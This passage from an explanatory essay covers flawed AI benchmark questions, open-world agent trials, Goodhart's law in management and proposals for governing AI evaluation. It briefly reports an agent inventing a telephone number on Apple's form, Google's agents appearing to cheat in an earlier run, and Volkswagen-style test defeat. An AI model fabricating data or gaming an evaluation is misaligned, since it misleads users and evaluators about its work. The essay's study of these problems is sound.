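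probability of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty of the question − ability of the model))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a question in place of one opponent. A more able model has a better chance on every question, so models that get one question right should tend to get the others right too. If the strongest models miss a question that the weakest ones answer correctly, the question may be flawed. In one safety test, for example, the prompt used "bird" as slang for a woman, and models that misunderstood it and wrote about an actual bird scored better.

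For each of nine benchmarks, the researchers took the results of 40 to 91 models and calculated how well each question's results agreed with those of the other questions. Experts then read the 50 most suspicious questions. In the benchmark where the method worked best, 42 of the 50 (84%) had real flaws. *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, gives 84% as the rate across all nine benchmarks, but in the paper it is the highest rate for any one benchmark.

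Even trivial flaws can affect a ranking. One GSM8K question asks for the price of 20 popsicles at $0.25 and four ice cream bars at $0.50. The grader accepted "$7" but not "$7.00", although the prices in the question have two decimals. Truong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from last on GSM8K before an earlier team revised the test, and second afterwards.

The hit rate is easier to judge next to the share of flawed questions in the whole test. In the first 100 questions of GSM8K, the researchers found flaws in about 30%, nearly all of them grading errors like the one above. A random sample of 50 from those 100 questions would include about 15 flawed ones. The researchers also had a language model, OpenAI's o1, review the 100 questions. Of the questions it called flawed, 98% were, so using it could save experts much of the reading.

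Neither rate shows how many flawed questions the method missed. It can't flag a question that every model gets wrong, because it has no differences between models to compare. For this reason, it would have missed some of the impossible tasks in SWE-bench Verified unless a model had memorised the answers. The method may also flag a good question that requires an unusual skill, and deleting that question would narrow the test. It also needs results from many different models, and Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 from at least ten organisations.

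Inspectors should therefore also read some cases at random, since only a random sample can show how common faults are overall. But a random sample can easily miss rare faults. If 6% of a large set of questions are flawed, a random sample of 50 will contain none of the flawed ones about 5% of the time. If an agent cheats in 1% of its runs, an inspector must read about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of finding an example. Inspectors should use the random sample to estimate the rate of faults and suspicious cases to find as many faults as possible.

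A list of faulty questions helps little unless someone fixes them. Sanmi Koyejo, one of the researchers, told Stanford HAI that reactions to the work had been "mixed". Most people agree that AI needs more reliable measurement, but they often don't want to commit to maintaining a test after publishing it. Each fix also makes new scores harder to compare with old ones.

### Watching an agent do real work

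A test with perfect questions can still leave out most of what a job involves. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving an agent one long task in the real world and reading the record of what it does. People may step in when something unrelated to the tested ability, such as a CAPTCHA, blocks the agent. An ordinary benchmark might count the blocked attempt as a failure, so benchmarks can understate what agents can do as well as overstate it.

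In the researchers' first trial, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 had to write a simple iPhone app and get it into the App Store. They cared less about the code than the paperwork, which included security certificates, a published privacy policy and Apple's forms. The agent built a breathing-exercise app and submitted it in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. People had to intervene five times. The researchers attribute four interventions to Apple's rules or a software crash and one to the agent, which had lost track of where its login details were.

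The total cost was about $1,000. The agent spent $25 building and submitting the app, and the rest checking whether Apple had replied. Partway through, without being prompted, it found a cheaper way to check, which cut the cost from $35 an hour to $3.

The record also contained problems that a pass mark would have hidden. The agent made up a telephone number for Apple's form instead of asking for a real one. The app had a sound switch that did nothing, and its screenshot in the store had formatting errors. Apple approved the app anyway, so even acceptance by a real company was only a rough proxy for quality.

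The main weakness is the small number of trials. A single success can't show whether an agent almost always succeeds or succeeds a third of the time and was lucky. A hundred repetitions would cost about $100,000 at the same rate and add a hundred breathing apps to Apple's review queue. Kapoor and colleagues accept that such trials can't rank models, because one model's results may vary more between runs than two models' results differ. Later trials also aren't strictly comparable, since an agent might find accounts of earlier ones online.

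The other problem is that the people who run a trial usually also report its results. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Did Google’s AI agents really build an operating system for $916?*, point out that the prompt ran to thousands of lines and that Google didn't report how many attempts it took to write the prompt. In an earlier run the agents had appeared to cheat. Google didn't release the prompt, the code or the record of the announced run, so outsiders couldn't check whether the agents had copied one of the many student operating systems online. Rabanser and colleagues still count the run as further evidence that agents can work for long periods without getting stuck.

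Kapoor and colleagues recommend stating in advance what a success would show, doing trial runs, watching the agent as it works, and publishing every intervention, the costs and the full record. In their own trial, they had to judge whether a software crash counted as the agent's failure, and readers can dispute that judgment only because they reported it.

### Giving people a way to improve

The safeguards so far make a number harder to abuse or make abuse easier to notice. The business writer Cedric Chin, who runs the site Commoncog, thinks managers need something else. In *Goodhart's Law isn't as useful as you might think*, he objects that the law describes a problem without telling anyone how to solve it. He prefers a more specific version that the statistician Brian Joiner developed from the ideas of W. Edwards Deming, who helped spread statistical quality control in postwar Japanese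 industry. In this version, people under pressure to reach a number can improve the system, distort the system or distort the data. Ambulance staff who "corrected" response times distorted the data, and Orange's engineers distorted the system when they split one request into six tickets.

Deming argued that most of a worker's results depend on the system, which only management can change. A target without a new method therefore leaves people with the two kinds of distortion. Suppose the café's internet connection is down for 10, 14, 9, 13, 11, 15 and 12 hours in seven successive weeks. If the owner sets a limit of ten hours a week, the technician will meet it in two of the seven weeks without changing anything. Blaming the technician for the week with 15 hours would also be pointless.

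*Statistical process control*, the method behind Deming's advice, estimates how much a figure varies when nothing has changed. One common rule is to take the average and add or subtract 2.66 times the average size of the change from one week to the next. For the café, this gives a range of about 2 to 22 hours (12 ± 9.8). All seven weeks fall inside it, so the owner should look for a cause that affects every week. A second connection from another provider might lower the whole range, but a technician without a budget can't buy one.

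Chin's main example is Amazon's Weekly Business Review, which separates results such as sales from inputs that staff can change directly. In the discussion of his Commoncog essay, a reader asked how Amazon knows that an input affects a result. Chin admitted that staff sometimes judge this "by feel", though he said they would object to the phrase and credit their deep understanding of customers. They can also test the link by changing an input for a few weeks and checking whether the result changes, which can reveal a wrong input before anyone spends a year on it. Another reader argued that every measure eventually stops being useful for decisions, so managers should plan to replace measures regularly.

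Most of the evidence for the method comes from people who have worked with it. Amazon had experience with input measures, but employees still padded their numbers on KiroRank. The ranking gave them an easy way to raise those numbers but no particular help in making better software, so Joiner's list would have predicted the padding.

Chin's objection is fair to the popular slogan but less so to the more detailed work on Goodhart's law, which does suggest remedies, such as discounting the top scorer's result when it is partly luck. The essay *trying to do something you probably shouldn't* goes further than Chin and treats worry about Goodhart's law as a sign of micromanagement. It argues that managers should agree on what a team will deliver and what resources it will get, then leave the rest to the team, though it doubts that many managers are lucky enough to do this. This approach would also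 be hard with AI agents, because someone still has to check what they delivered.

### Governing AI by inquiry and by numbers

Regulators face the same choice between controlling a number and examining the work behind it. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, 2026) proposes that those who oversee AI should spend much of their effort checking whether their own tests still work. It compares current AI tests to the emissions test that Volkswagen defeated with software that recognised when a car was being tested. It also argues that replacing each failed benchmark with a harder one only delays the next failure.

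They propose a standing body to look for warning signs, such as scores that suddenly approach the maximum or that improve while real-world results do not. Every major set of tests would become invalid on a set date unless somebody showed that it still worked. Evaluators with different incentives would check one another, and separate scores would replace a single overall grade. An AI hiring system, for example, could get one score for how well it identifies suitable candidates, another for whether it selects different groups at equal rates, and a third for whether it works equally well on new kinds of applicants.

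The overseers would specify a procedure instead of a fixed target. Engineers, independent researchers and affected users would meet regularly to ask who was being harmed and what would count as evidence of failure. Gasser and colleagues see a start in the US rules for AI-enabled medical devices, which require a company to describe in advance how it will change a device and test the changes. But they concede that the institutions overseeing AI can't yet work the way they propose.

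They overstate how fast and how surely tests fail. They write that models adapt during evaluation, but taking a test doesn't normally change a model's parameters without further training. They also call the decay of a heavily used benchmark inevitable, but ImageNet is at least a partial exception, since after years of use it still ranked models in much the same order as new photographs did. An expiry date that forces a review would be better than one that automatically retires the test.

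Inquiry without comparable numbers also has weaknesses. A company with good lawyers might persuade a panel that its system is safe, and two panels could reach different verdicts on similar systems. Gasser and colleagues acknowledge that regulators want clear thresholds and that buyers want to compare products. *The Limits of Data*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that standard categories and repeatable methods make data powerful but limit what people can collect. Kapoor and colleagues want to keep benchmarks because they give researchers a shared target, which open-world trials cannot provide.

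Comparable numbers also show slow changes that no single inquiry would find. The National Audit Office could compare 12-hour waits in A&E with those before the pandemic only because hospitals had been recording waits for years. The comparison would have been impossible if the NHS had changed its definition of a wait every time somebody found a way around it.

Regulators can replace a worn-out test and still compare new results with old ones if they run both versions side by side for a while. Bean and colleagues recommend this to anyone who revises a benchmark. Recht and colleagues, for example, fitted a straight line to models' scores on the old and new ImageNet tests, which allows a rough conversion from one to the other. If some models had fallen far from the line, that would have been a reason to investigate them.
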